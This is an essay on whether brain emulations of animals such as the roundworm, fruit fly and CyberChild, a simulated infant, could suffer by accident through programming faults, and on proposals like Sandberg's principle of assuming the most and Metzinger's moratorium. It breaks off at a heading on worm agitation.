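# Accidental suffering in animal brain emulations

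## Brain emulation, pain and the ways a copy could go wrong

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular nervous system that reproduces the system's outputs by running the same internal processes, at a level of detail the modellers choose. Neuroscientists are working towards emulations of small animals, chiefly the roundworm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, and they have modelled pieces of mouse brain. Some want to understand how circuits produce behaviour, and others want to test treatments. A good emulation might also replace live animals in experiments. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which announces a talk by the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, describes a perfect software copy as "the ideal lab animal". In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) writes that scientists could re-create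 the brain function of a small animal within several years.

An emulated animal brain may feel nothing. If it can feel, it can presumably suffer, and a programming error or something the modellers left out might cause it to. The modellers might never find out, because nobody knows for certain which parts of a brain produce suffering.

### From living animal to running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. Researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and then build a model from both sets of data and give it a body.

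Researchers rely heavily on calcium imaging to record neural activity. Neurons carry a fluorescent marker that brightens when they are active. The method can record many neurons at once, but it often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too few to detect the individual spikes (brief electrical pulses) that most neurons use to signal. Electrodes can detect spikes, but they miss most of the neurons. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how others respond, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than recording alone.

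Mapping a brain destroys it. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. The images show the shapes of cells well but hold little information about which transmitter a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and these determine how strongly one neuron acts on another.

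The modeller then writes equations for each neuron. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge and spikes when its voltage crosses a threshold. The connectome supplies the wiring, and recordings, where they exist, help set the remaining parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often don't determine a single set of parameters, so models with rather different internal workings can match the same data. Finally, the modeller feeds the model simulated sensory input and uses its outputs to move a virtual or robotic body.

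In the report and on its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they put the position in the autumn of 2025 roughly as follows.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets | about half of the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands of neurons |
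| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about a million neurons of cortex |

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that many people use interchangeably, following a distinction that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

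A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

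The difference matters for animals because behaviour alone is poor evidence of suffering. A programmer could make a cartoon mouse squeal whenever a user clicks on its tail, and nobody would worry about the mouse. An emulation raises concern because its internal workings resemble those of an animal's brain.

To distinguish the two, Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation". A model meets it if it covers approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate synapse-level connectome, includes diverse cell types, uses at least point neurons (model neurons with no spatial shape, such as integrate-and-fire neurons) and runs on the timescale of spikes. In the report, "whole brain" means at least 90% of the neurons, while on the website it means at least 95% of both neurons and brain volume.

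That list omits neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond, often over long distances and for long periods. It also omits glia (the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system), learning and a body. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation and still lack much of what produces and regulates an animal's moods. Qualifying also doesn't establish the model's fidelity, meaning how closely its activity and behaviour match measurements from the real animal, and the field has no agreed standard for measuring that. Many of the "brain uploads" in the news, including the fly models, lie somewhere between simulation and emulation.

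### Nociception, pain and suffering

Nociception is the process of detecting and responding to harmful stimuli. It starts in nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to damaging or nearly damaging stimuli, and it can happen without any feeling. For example, if someone with a complete spinal cord injury is pricked on the sole of the foot, the leg may pull away because the reflex circuit lies in the cord below the injury. The person feels nothing because the signal never reaches the brain.

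Pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind normally linked to injury. It has a sensory side (where it is and how strong) and an affective side (how bad it is). Suffering here means any experience that is bad for the one who has it, including fear, distress and hunger as well as pain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) uses the word more narrowly, treating pain as a single property of experience and suffering as a related but more complex class of states. The broad sense suits animals better, because a starved or terrified fish is badly off even if its state doesn't meet a narrower definition. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

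So a virtual animal's recoil is weak evidence of pain, just as the leg's is. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model whose outputs aren't connected to anything could have an aversive signal (activity that marks a situation as one to avoid) without any visible recoil.

### Four routes to accidental suffering

Philosophers who oppose building conscious machines point to two general problems, according to Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022): engineering errors, and the inability to tell whether a created being is conscious and in what way. The second makes the first worse, because researchers who do not know that a being is suffering will not stop it. The causes of suffering can be more specific in animal emulations.

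- A software or parameter error, such as a wrong sign or a threshold set too low, can keep a harm-signalling circuit firing when nothing is harming the virtual animal.
- An omitted component may be the very cell type or chemical that normally quiets an aversive state, so that the state starts and nothing ends it.
- A missing or wrong body and environment can leave the model without the signals that tell an animal it is whole, fed and safe.
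- Someone can drive an aversive circuit without knowing what it does, for instance by using its neurons as a convenient input.

None of these faults has to cause pain. A random fault in a brain model probably produces silence or meaningless noise more often than anything like distress, and it could remove the capacity for pain as easily as trigger pain. But distress does not make a model crash, so to its builders, a model in distress may look like one that runs well and has rather high activity in some region.

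### Whether a digital model can feel

The concern about accidental suffering in emulations assumes functionalism, the view that a system needs the right functional organisation to feel, meaning the right pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever they are made of. A model on an ordinary computer requires the somewhat stronger assumption that this organisation is computational. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who rejects this stronger assumption, calls it computational functionalism.

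Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives the best-known argument on the functionalist side. Suppose tiny devices replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time, and each device responds to inputs exactly as the neuron it replaces did. The person's behaviour cannot change, because every remaining part receives the same signals it would have received from the original neurons. By the end, the brain is entirely artificial, and experience must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

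If experience vanished when a single neuron was replaced, that replacement could be divided into ten smaller ones. Either the loss would then spread over several steps, which is fading, or a whole mind would depend on some fragment of a neuron, which is very hard to believe. If experience faded, then halfway through there would be a person who had lost, say, all colour from their vision but sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too, so he concludes that experience would remain. He calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences.

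He also argues that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, so without a principled difference between the two, he sees no reason to favour neurons.

Chalmers's argument against fading experience doesn't directly apply to animal emulations. It depends on a subject that has beliefs about its own experience and would be badly wrong about them if that experience faded. A fruit fly may have no such beliefs, in which case it would not be mistaken about anything if its experience half faded. To apply the argument to flies, one has to accept the general principle based on the human case and assume that it holds for animals too. Chalmers also assumes perfect duplicates, and a faulty copy is by definition not a duplicate of the healthy animal. To conclude that a faulty copy could suffer, one must also assume that feeling survives a good deal of inaccuracy. People with brain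 damage still feel, which gives this assumption some support, but their remaining neurons are biological.

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) collects several objections to the neuron-replacement thought experiment. The philosopher Ned Block argues that it begs the question, because if experience depends on the material, it would fade as the material was replaced, and the person might not notice. Others doubt that the replacements could exist. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, which would tie its signalling to its own upkeep. If no silicon part can do everything a neuron does, behaviour will change as neurons are replaced,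 and the puzzle about unchanged behaviour doesn't arise.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues against the idea that copying the wiring would copy the mind. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many neuropeptides. Yet drugs that act on such chemicals can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. He concludes that anyone who accepts this evidence has two options. One is the biological theory of consciousness, defended by Block, which holds that experience requires the specific neural hardware. The other is what Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism, which holds that organisation still matters, but at a level below whole neurons, perhaps far below.

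Part of Block's evidence for the biological theory is a memory experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter picks afterwards, but only three or four in total if asked for all twelve. Block infers that they experienced all twelve, so experience is richer than what a person can report or use. If he is right, that counts against theories that identify consciousness with availability for report. It is much weaker evidence against Chalmers's principle, which concerns the brain's full causal organisation, including any processing of the unreported letters. Mandelbaum does not endorse the biological theory, and says only that it is still viable and badly underspecified.

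The economist Robin Hanson was unimpressed, replying in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that people who discuss emulation have long expected to need detail from inside the cell, and that nobody knows much about which things are conscious anyway. Both points seem fair, but they don't help determine whether a given model of a fly feels something.

Seth goes further than Mandelbaum. On his view, which he calls biological naturalism, only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions. Predictions about the inside of the body serve mainly to keep the body within safe limits, and he thinks emotions, with their good or bad character, are how this regulation feels. The regulation extends down to individual cells, which continuously maintain and rebuild themselves. A computer does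 not maintain itself in this way and has no stake in its own survival. Brain activity also can't be separated from the brain the way a program can be separated from the computer running it.

Chalmers and Seth both discuss a simulated rainstorm and agree that, in Seth's words, "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." But Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect, while Seth thinks it is more like wetness. This is their central disagreement, and no experiment has settled it. Adding more detail to the simulation would not change Seth's view, because he counts even what Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation as a simulation if it runs on a digital machine.

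Kleiner's commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism* argues that most of the properties Seth relies on in his positive case may not be unique to living things. If a machine could have them, being alive would not be the requirement for consciousness. Seth says that his case may be wrong in the details or altogether.

### Acting on a moderate probability

People can decide how to treat a model without settling this dispute. The chance that an emulation can feel is roughly the chance that the animal can feel, times the chance that the right computation is enough for feeling, times the chance that the model contains enough of that computation. For illustration, if these chances were one in two, one in four and one in five for a fruit fly model, the chance that the model can feel would be about one in forty.

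If the chance of suffering is one in forty, it makes sense to spend an afternoon finding out what a set of neurons does before stimulating it, but it is much less clear that it makes sense to give up the project. At one in a billion, even the afternoon would be hard to justify, so the argument needs a moderate probability of suffering, not just a conceivable one. Reasonable people will estimate the probabilities differently, but it takes a good deal of confidence in Seth's view, or in the insentience of flies, to make the combined probability negligible.

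The number of copies, however, could make accidental suffering worse. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation can run in several copies at once and that its owner can stop, delete or restore it. A laboratory could leave a thousand copies running over a weekend. Identical copies on identical machines presumably either all feel or all don't, so running more of them does not reduce the chance of suffering, and it increases the harm if the laboratory wrongly assumed they feel nothing. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) also expresses the most alarm about mass production combined with our inability to assess what the products feel.

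BioEdge reports that Sandberg's rule is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. The rule is easy to apply, and it ties protection to the species, so a mouse model gets more care than a worm model. But it ignores how accurate the model is, so a crude model of a mouse brain would get the same treatment as a near-perfect copy.

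If the objectors are right, the consequences depend on which of them is right. Should feeling require living tissue, no digital emulation suffers, whatever its faults. *Replication Ethics* (2017) draws the obvious conclusion for human emulations, that without consciousness they presumably have no ethical weight, and the same would go for a fly. Caution would then have had a real cost, because every experiment that a strict rule kept off the computer might have gone ahead on a live animal. (Emulation will not spare animals at first. Sandberg has noted, according to Gizmodo, that developing accurate simulations will probably take animal testing.)

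Subneural functionalism implies that today's models are probably too coarse to feel, because they mostly leave out the chemistry. But Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy for the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, in which researchers add molecular data until they learn which details a faithful emulation needs. Each success would weaken this reason to doubt that emulations can feel.

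If consciousness depends on living material, the concern shifts to laboratories that work with living neural tissue. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more lifelike, and some groups already connect living neurons to computer chips. Others grow brain organoids, which are small clumps of human neural tissue. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, is sceptical that current organoids are sentient, because they lack a working brainstem, as do brain-dead humans, who are not sentient. But he thinks it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility of organoids becoming sentient.

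## CyberChild, a simulated infant, and the first warnings

Unlike most people who model brains, Rodney Cotterill, a biophysicist at the Technical University of Denmark, hoped that he might create consciousness. *CyberChild* (Cotterill 2003) describes a simulated human infant that he was building to search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes that accompany experience. The project was at a very early stage, and he had seen no suggestion of consciousness so far, but he saw no fundamental reason why it could not develop. He had given the infant pain receptors, so if he had succeeded, hunger and discomfort would probably have been among the first things it felt.

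### A body with needs

CyberChild has two senses, hearing and touch, and muscles for feeding, bladder control and vocalisation, its equivalent of crying. It also has a stomach, a bladder and a blood sugar level. Activity uses up the sugar, and milk restores it. The program converts digested milk into urine, which fills the bladder and adds to the infant's discomfort. When the blood sugar reaches zero, the infant counts as dead.

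The pain receptors respond to hunger when both the milk in the stomach and the blood sugar are low. They also respond to a full bladder and an unchanged nappy. CyberChild can raise a bottle to its mouth and tense its bladder muscle, but to stay alive it also has to communicate its state to a human operator, who has to act on it.

CyberChild's brain follows the known circuitry of mammals. It has separate regions for areas including the hippocampus, the amygdala, parts of the thalamus and several motor areas of the cortex, with about 20 units in each (Sandberg counts 21). Each unit is either on or off and represents a group of neurons. About half of the units in a region are on at any time. Some connections carry copies of muscle commands from the motor regions back to the sensory ones, because Cotterill believed that consciousness depends on such feedback. Fifty regions of this size would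 have about a thousand units, a few times the number of neurons in a roundworm.

If CyberChild could feel, a programming fault could make it suffer. A programmer might write "or" instead of "and" in the rule for hunger, and the pain receptors would then respond whenever the stomach emptied, even if the infant had plenty of sugar in its blood. Or a rounding error might stop the blood sugar from ever reaching zero, and the infant would then starve without dying. If the operator had gone home for the weekend, it would keep calling until Monday. Neither fault would crash the program, and an operator might mistake the first for the normal behavior of a demanding baby.

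Cotterill's test for consciousness also required the infant to be in need. He thought the evolutionary advantage of consciousness is that it lets an animal acquire new reflexes during its life, so he planned to watch whether CyberChild learned any, for example by changing how it communicated with the operator. This would have been weak evidence, since a very simple program can learn which sound brings milk without feeling hungry. But by his own theory, Cotterill would have had more reason to think the hunger was real as the infant got better at reporting it. He died in 2007, and the work seems to have stopped.

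### Why such a small model worried Sandberg

Other groups have simulated far more neurons.

| Model | Size | What it models |
|---|---|---|
| CyberChild | about 20 units per region | many brain regions, with a body and needs |
| Spaun, from the University of Waterloo | 2.5 million neurons | a simplified brain that performs cognitive tasks |
| Simulation by Anders Lansner's laboratory, 2009 | 22 million neurons | a generic piece of cortex |
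| A Japanese simulation | 1.73 billion neurons | simplified neurons with little structure |
| Eugene Izhikevich's simulation | 100 billion neurons | randomly connected neurons |

Sandberg nevertheless singled out CyberChild as a cause for concern. Its few units form a fairly complex network of many regions, and he thinks this makes it more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, which solves problems but hardly has a body. CyberChild is also easy to compare with Lansner's simulation, because running out of milk is clearly bad for it. It's hard to say what would be bad for Lansner's simulation, which shows some of the rhythms that electrodes pick up from real cortex but is a generic patch of tissue with nothing to seek or avoid.

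He said in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that no existing simulation worried him, though he expected that to change within a few years. He has also given a reason to discount small networks. He told Live Science that he once switched off his office computer, realised that he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor. CyberChild is probably simpler than that too. Its amygdala is made of 20 switches and has little in common with a real one except some of its connections.

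These views are compatible if structure and size bear on different questions. CyberChild's structure is a guide to what it would feel if it felt anything, namely hunger and discomfort. It's much weaker evidence that a thousand or so switches are enough to feel anything at all. A generic piece of cortex may have enough neurons, but nobody can say what it would feel or whether the feeling would be pleasant or unpleasant.

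### Would early artificial minds suffer from their defects?

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger makes a more general argument against building conscious machines. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes it at length. He asks the reader to imagine scientists who want to genetically engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study how such children develop. Any ethics committee would presumably refuse. He argues that the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for consciousness could be just like those infants. They would have all kinds of deficits and would "subjectively experience those deficits". They would also have no political lobby and no representative on an ethics committee.

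Two later philosophers, John Basl (2013) and Sander Beckers (2018), share Metzinger's fear that researchers will create suffering by accident. According to Chomanski, all three suspect this could happen on an enormous scale. Metzinger wants an outright ban, while Basl proposes more modest ways of reducing the risk. Basl points out that no one oversees research on artificial consciousness to protect its subjects, as review committees do for research on animals. He thinks researchers are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare without oversight and training.

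Metzinger's comparison gets some of its force from things other than suffering. Most people would object to engineering children with deficits for research even if the children turned out to be happy, because it would use them as instruments and deprive them of abilities they could have had. Many disabled people live good lives, and someone born without a sense of smell may not miss it. So a deficit does not automatically make its owner suffer. It is more likely to do so when it leaves a need in place and takes away the means of satisfying it. CyberChild has this arrangement by design, since it gets hungry and cannot keep itself fed. (So do real infants, but they have parents.)

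Other defects abolish experience, and in epilepsy rather similar faults can either abolish it or cause distress. A seizure that starts in both halves of the brain usually makes a person unconscious, while one that stays within part of the temporal lobe can leave the person awake and terrified for no reason. In both cases too many neurons fire together, and the effect depends in large part on where they are.

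Metzinger could reply that he is only talking about machines that are already conscious, so defects that abolish experience are irrelevant. That seems right, but then he hasn't shown how often a defective model would suffer. That depends on how likely the model is to feel anything, and how likely its experience is to differ from a healthy animal's. As a model becomes more accurate, the first chance probably rises and the second probably falls. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the two could combine.

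| Model | Chance that it feels | Chance that it suffers badly if it feels | Overall chance of bad suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Partly accurate | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Faithful | 90% | 10% | 9% |

With these numbers, the danger is greatest at intermediate accuracy, where models can feel but still have serious faults. CyberChild presumably belongs in the first row. Emulations of small animals may be moving towards the second, if a digital model can feel at all. Different numbers could shift the peak or remove it, and the third column is the hardest to estimate.

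There is one fairly good reason to make the figures in that column high for inaccurate models. An animal in permanent agony would feed and breed badly, so natural selection has tended to give animals ways of ending pain and fear once these have served their purpose. Early models have not gone through that selection. Their builders keep the version whose output best fits the data, whether or not it has a working way of calming down. But a fault could also leave a model stuck in contentment, and nobody knows whether that would be more common than being stuck in distress.

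### The principle of assuming the most

Sandberg also expects some early emulations to be damaged. He told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations that "we have a duty to take care of", but he wants researchers to proceed carefully rather than stop. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Under his principle of assuming the most, researchers should suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*) and treat it as they would treat the original, "absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica).

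Sandberg expects that people will disagree about whether software can suffer and will have no easy way to prove it. Some are already certain that it can't. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, for example, maintains in Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* that simulated animals could never think or feel. Sandberg responds to such certainty by arguing that humans have only ever been flesh and blood, so we may know of no suffering software just because we have not had the chance to meet it. Treating an emulated animal well is also often fairly easy, since its owner may be able to give it virtual painkillers.

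Another of his arguments does not depend on the emulation's feelings. If it's cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, he writes, the same cruel impulse is present in someone who pinches the tail of an emulated mouse. This may be a good reason not to torment virtual animals, but it does not apply to accidents, because a programmer who gets a sign wrong has no cruel impulse.

The rule also offers some guidance on damaged emulations. Sandberg worries that researchers may be forbidden to switch off damaged human emulations, and could end up with many "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. But laboratories routinely kill animals in severe pain, so a researcher who treated an emulated mouse like a live one could switch it off, and perhaps should. The researcher would first have to notice that something was wrong.

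Sandberg's condition about evidence addresses the objection that the rule ignores how accurate a model is. He gave Ars Technica two examples of evidence that a model lacks the animal's consciousness. One is electrical activity that doesn't look like the real animal's, which would suggest that the simulation is not close at all. The other is activity resembling an epileptic seizure. He thinks a model in that state is probably not conscious either, but finds it more worrying because it is closer to the real animal.

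His first example is hard to apply to accidental suffering. A model with a fault that keeps its pain circuits firing will also have activity that doesn't look like a healthy animal's. If researchers treated every mismatch as a sign that the model feels nothing, they would withdraw protection from the models that most need it. It would be safer to consider the kind of mismatch. Silence or unstructured noise throughout the model would be decent evidence against feeling, but an otherwise normal pattern with one overactive region would not be. Researchers could also compare the model's activity with recordings from animals in pain, where these exist, as well as from healthy ones.

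Sandberg thinks further evidence may have to wait for a human emulation, because people could ask it whether it feels conscious or is in pain. He expects researchers to emulate animals first, so the answers would come late. They also might not convince anyone. A faithful emulation of a person who says "yes, I'm conscious" will say the same thing whether or not it feels anything, because it reproduces the processes that led to the original's answer. Someone who believes that only living systems can feel would also expect that reply.

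Michael Cook, who edits MercatorNet, objects to this line of thought. He argues that if respect should be proportional to consciousness, the reasoning used to protect mice will eventually lead to enforceable rights for software. He finds that absurd and concludes that people have misunderstood animal rights. But protecting a program that really was in agony would not be obviously absurd, and if software can't suffer, this reasoning is no basis for giving it rights.

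Cook also imagines a researcher who tests a drug on an emulated hamster to find out whether it causes pain or nausea. He says the software would be useful as long as it could suffer. The researcher only needs the model to reproduce the activity that accompanies nausea, though, whether or not the model feels it. But if functionalism is true, a model that reproduces this activity in enough detail would also feel sick. Leaving out nausea to protect the virtual hamster would defeat the purpose of the test.

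### An infant copied from nobody

Cotterill based CyberChild on general knowledge of mammalian circuits and on the needs and behaviour of a newborn human, not on a scan of an infant's brain. CyberChild therefore lacks the original that the principle requires, so "the corresponding animal" could mean several things.

If the corresponding animal is a human infant, no one should run CyberChild without constant care or let it starve to see what happens. If it is a mammal in general, the usual rules for laboratory mammals would apply, and these permit some pain for a good enough scientific purpose. By number of units, the closest match might be a roundworm, and even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. Or perhaps no animal corresponds to CyberChild, in which case the principle offers it no protection. The principle provides no way to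 choose among these answers.

The condition about evidence doesn't help, because there is no real animal whose electrical activity anyone could compare with CyberChild's. At best, one could compare individual circuits with their counterparts in mammals, but a region of 20 switches leaves little to compare.

A composite of many brains raises a milder form of the same problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary emulation based on scans of thousands of human volunteers. Many of Emma's parameters start out as averages across those brains, and according to the story, it would be a stretch to credit Emma with beliefs or desires at that stage. Emma's species is at least clear, but an average of many working brains may not be a working brain, so Emma's initial state need not correspond to the mental state of any person. Animal models that combine data from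 several individuals could have the same problem.

For models like CyberChild, looking at what produces the distress probably makes more sense than searching for a matching animal. The company Soul Machines later built two kinds of simulated people that differ in this respect. BabyX, a simulation of an 18-month-old child, has circuits for fear, anger, distress and three other basic emotions. These circuits change the levels of eight simulated brain chemicals, which in turn alter its breathing, heart rate and movements. The company also makes adult avatars for talking to customers. A basic version of these follows rules written by people, such as one that makes it look worried when the user is angry.

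A scripted avatar and BabyX can both look upset. The rule that produces the avatar's worried look fully explains it, so there's little reason to suspect anything more. BabyX's distress comes from a simplified copy of the mechanism that produces distress in mammals, and whether the copy is good enough to involve feeling is a real question. CyberChild belongs with BabyX, though its mechanism is much simpler. Someone still has to decide how much of the mechanism is enough, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

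### Who should decide, and by what rule

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology" until 2050. It would ban all research that directly aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks doing so. He allowed that further work on the ethics might justify lifting the ban earlier or extending it.

The ban would clearly cover CyberChild, because Cotterill was aiming at consciousness. It is less clear whether it would cover neuroscientists who model flies and fish. They usually want to explain behaviour, and a modeller who sincerely believes that programs can't feel is not knowingly risking anything. A ban worded this way could even reward a laboratory for never investigating whether its models can feel. But a ban on every model that might conceivably feel would stop a great deal of harmless research. Chomanski also objects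 to outlawing emulations altogether, arguing that society would lose whatever benefits they could bring and that the work might move to black markets run by unscrupulous people.

Sandberg's principle lets research continue case by case, but it relies on modellers to apply it to their own work. He acknowledges that it is comfortable to think a simulation is just a simulation, that someone who raises doubts at a planning meeting creates extra work and arguments, and that people are reluctant to reconsider once they have decided something doesn't matter morally. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* gives an example. In 2024, Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks underlying the progression of Parkinson's disease, and asserted in passing that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike interventions on living people. They may well be right about their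 own model, but another laboratory could make the same claim about a much more detailed one.

The kind of outside oversight that Basl finds lacking would help with that. Chomanski is sceptical because there is little solid evidence that review boards protect study participants, and researchers lack workable criteria for measuring whether they do. He is no more hopeful about extending animal protection law. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, so extending it to emulations might still leave emulated mice unprotected. These problems suggest that oversight would be imperfect, but it could still catch a careless mistake.

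Chomanski's own proposal starts from vulnerability. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition: one being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. CyberChild fits this almost exactly, since it needs milk that only the operator can supply, and the operator can choose to withhold it. Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, except that an emulation may stay dependent for its whole existence.

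To decide whether anyone may create such a being, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a man called Balthasar give a frozen embryo a human life. In return, the child will carry a hidden device with which Balthasar can alter its moods and personality or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone in his world always did what justice requires, but accepting would clearly be wrong in a world of sadists. Real people fall somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on institutions that give people incentives to treat the vulnerable well.

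Chomanski thinks competition would protect emulations better than a single authority would. Humanlike emulations could earn money, pay agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if they were unhappy with the service. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. Chomanski admits that this will probably not work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts and can hardly communicate what they want. For them, he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give outsiders a reason to look for mistreated emulations. He acknowledges that it would also give those outsiders a financial interest in the mistreatment, and that some jurisdictions might define abuse narrowly to attract research.

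His proposal addresses the abuse of power, which is a different problem from accidents. He stipulates that Balthasar's device is faultless. If it sometimes failed, the child could suffer terribly even in the world where everyone is perfectly just. Before he turns to vulnerability, he also assumes for the sake of argument that people can tell when emulations suffer and can prevent their pointless suffering. Both assumptions are reasonable for his question, but accidental suffering occurs when they fail.

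Lawsuits would run into the same difficulty. A plaintiff would need to show that a model was in distress, and the best evidence would often be the laboratory's own recordings of the model's internal activity. A laboratory that feared being sued could protect itself by recording less.

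## The roundworm and the signals its wiring diagram leaves out

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after roughly 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed micrographs. The worm should be the easiest animal to emulate, but nobody has yet built a model that matches the full range of its neural activity and behaviour.

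Besides signaling through synapses, worm neurons release neuropeptides, small protein fragments that drift through the body and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Some neuropeptides keep a worm agitated after something has disturbed it, and others seem to help it settle, so a model without them could show agitation for too long or too short a time.

### Why the wiring diagram was not enough

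The 1986 map records about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the map combines pieces of several worms, and later work found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

A model also needs each neuron's electrical properties. Researchers can measure these with a fine glass electrode, but they have to cut the worm open and can test only one or a few cells at a time. Modellers therefore guess many values or borrow them from other species. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a poor fit. The functions of many of the worm's neurons are also still unknown, as Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans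 connectome*.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues tried to get around the missing biology by training artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A network that could do this would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

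### What the worm models can do

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate the whole worm. Its model crawls, and OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the team checked the crawling against measurements of real worms. In its roadmap, OpenWorm lists 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and simulation runs of 15 milliseconds among the working features, and automated validation among the missing ones. The team plans to add responses to touch, chemicals and temperature later.

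The model's nociceptors currently differ from its other neurons only in their connections, and nothing in the virtual world can activate them. A 15-millisecond run is also far too short for anything like distress. A real worm can stay agitated for two minutes after a fright, 8,000 times as long.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, has fewer neurons (136) but models them in much more detail, with 14 types of ion channel. It also has a soft body with 96 muscles, and its movements affect what it senses next. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. The team checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings and gave the others the properties of similar cells.

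BAAIWorm's synapses were adjusted until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, without holding each synapse to the transmitter that the real neuron uses. A synapse that excites in the worm could therefore inhibit in the model, and the overall activity might still look right. This is harmless if the aim is to reproduce a zigzag movement, but it would matter a good deal if the synapse belonged to a circuit that calms the animal down.

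A third model, modWorm, probably comes closest to responding to harm. According to the thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans*, modWorm combines the complete connectome with a body whose posture affects the neurons. It crawls forwards and backwards, and it also turns and avoids things when given well-timed stimuli. But Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no worm simulation accounted for neuropeptides.

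### From a harmful chemical to a retreat

The worm's main nociceptors are a pair of neurons called ASH. They detect irritating chemicals, a touch on the nose, and concentrated solutions, such as glycerol, that would draw water out of the body. ASH sends signals through synapses to a few command neurons, chiefly the pairs AVA, AVD and AVE. These drive the motor neurons that make the worm crawl backward.

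A tap on the worm's dish triggers the same retreat. Touch neurons along the body detect the vibration and activate the command neurons without going through ASH. Either way, the reversal ends within about ten seconds.

This is nociception followed by a reflex, and a model with the right wiring and roughly the right connection strengths could reproduce it. If a programmer set ASH's threshold too low, the virtual worm would back away from nothing, and an observer would probably notice.

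### What keeps the worm agitated

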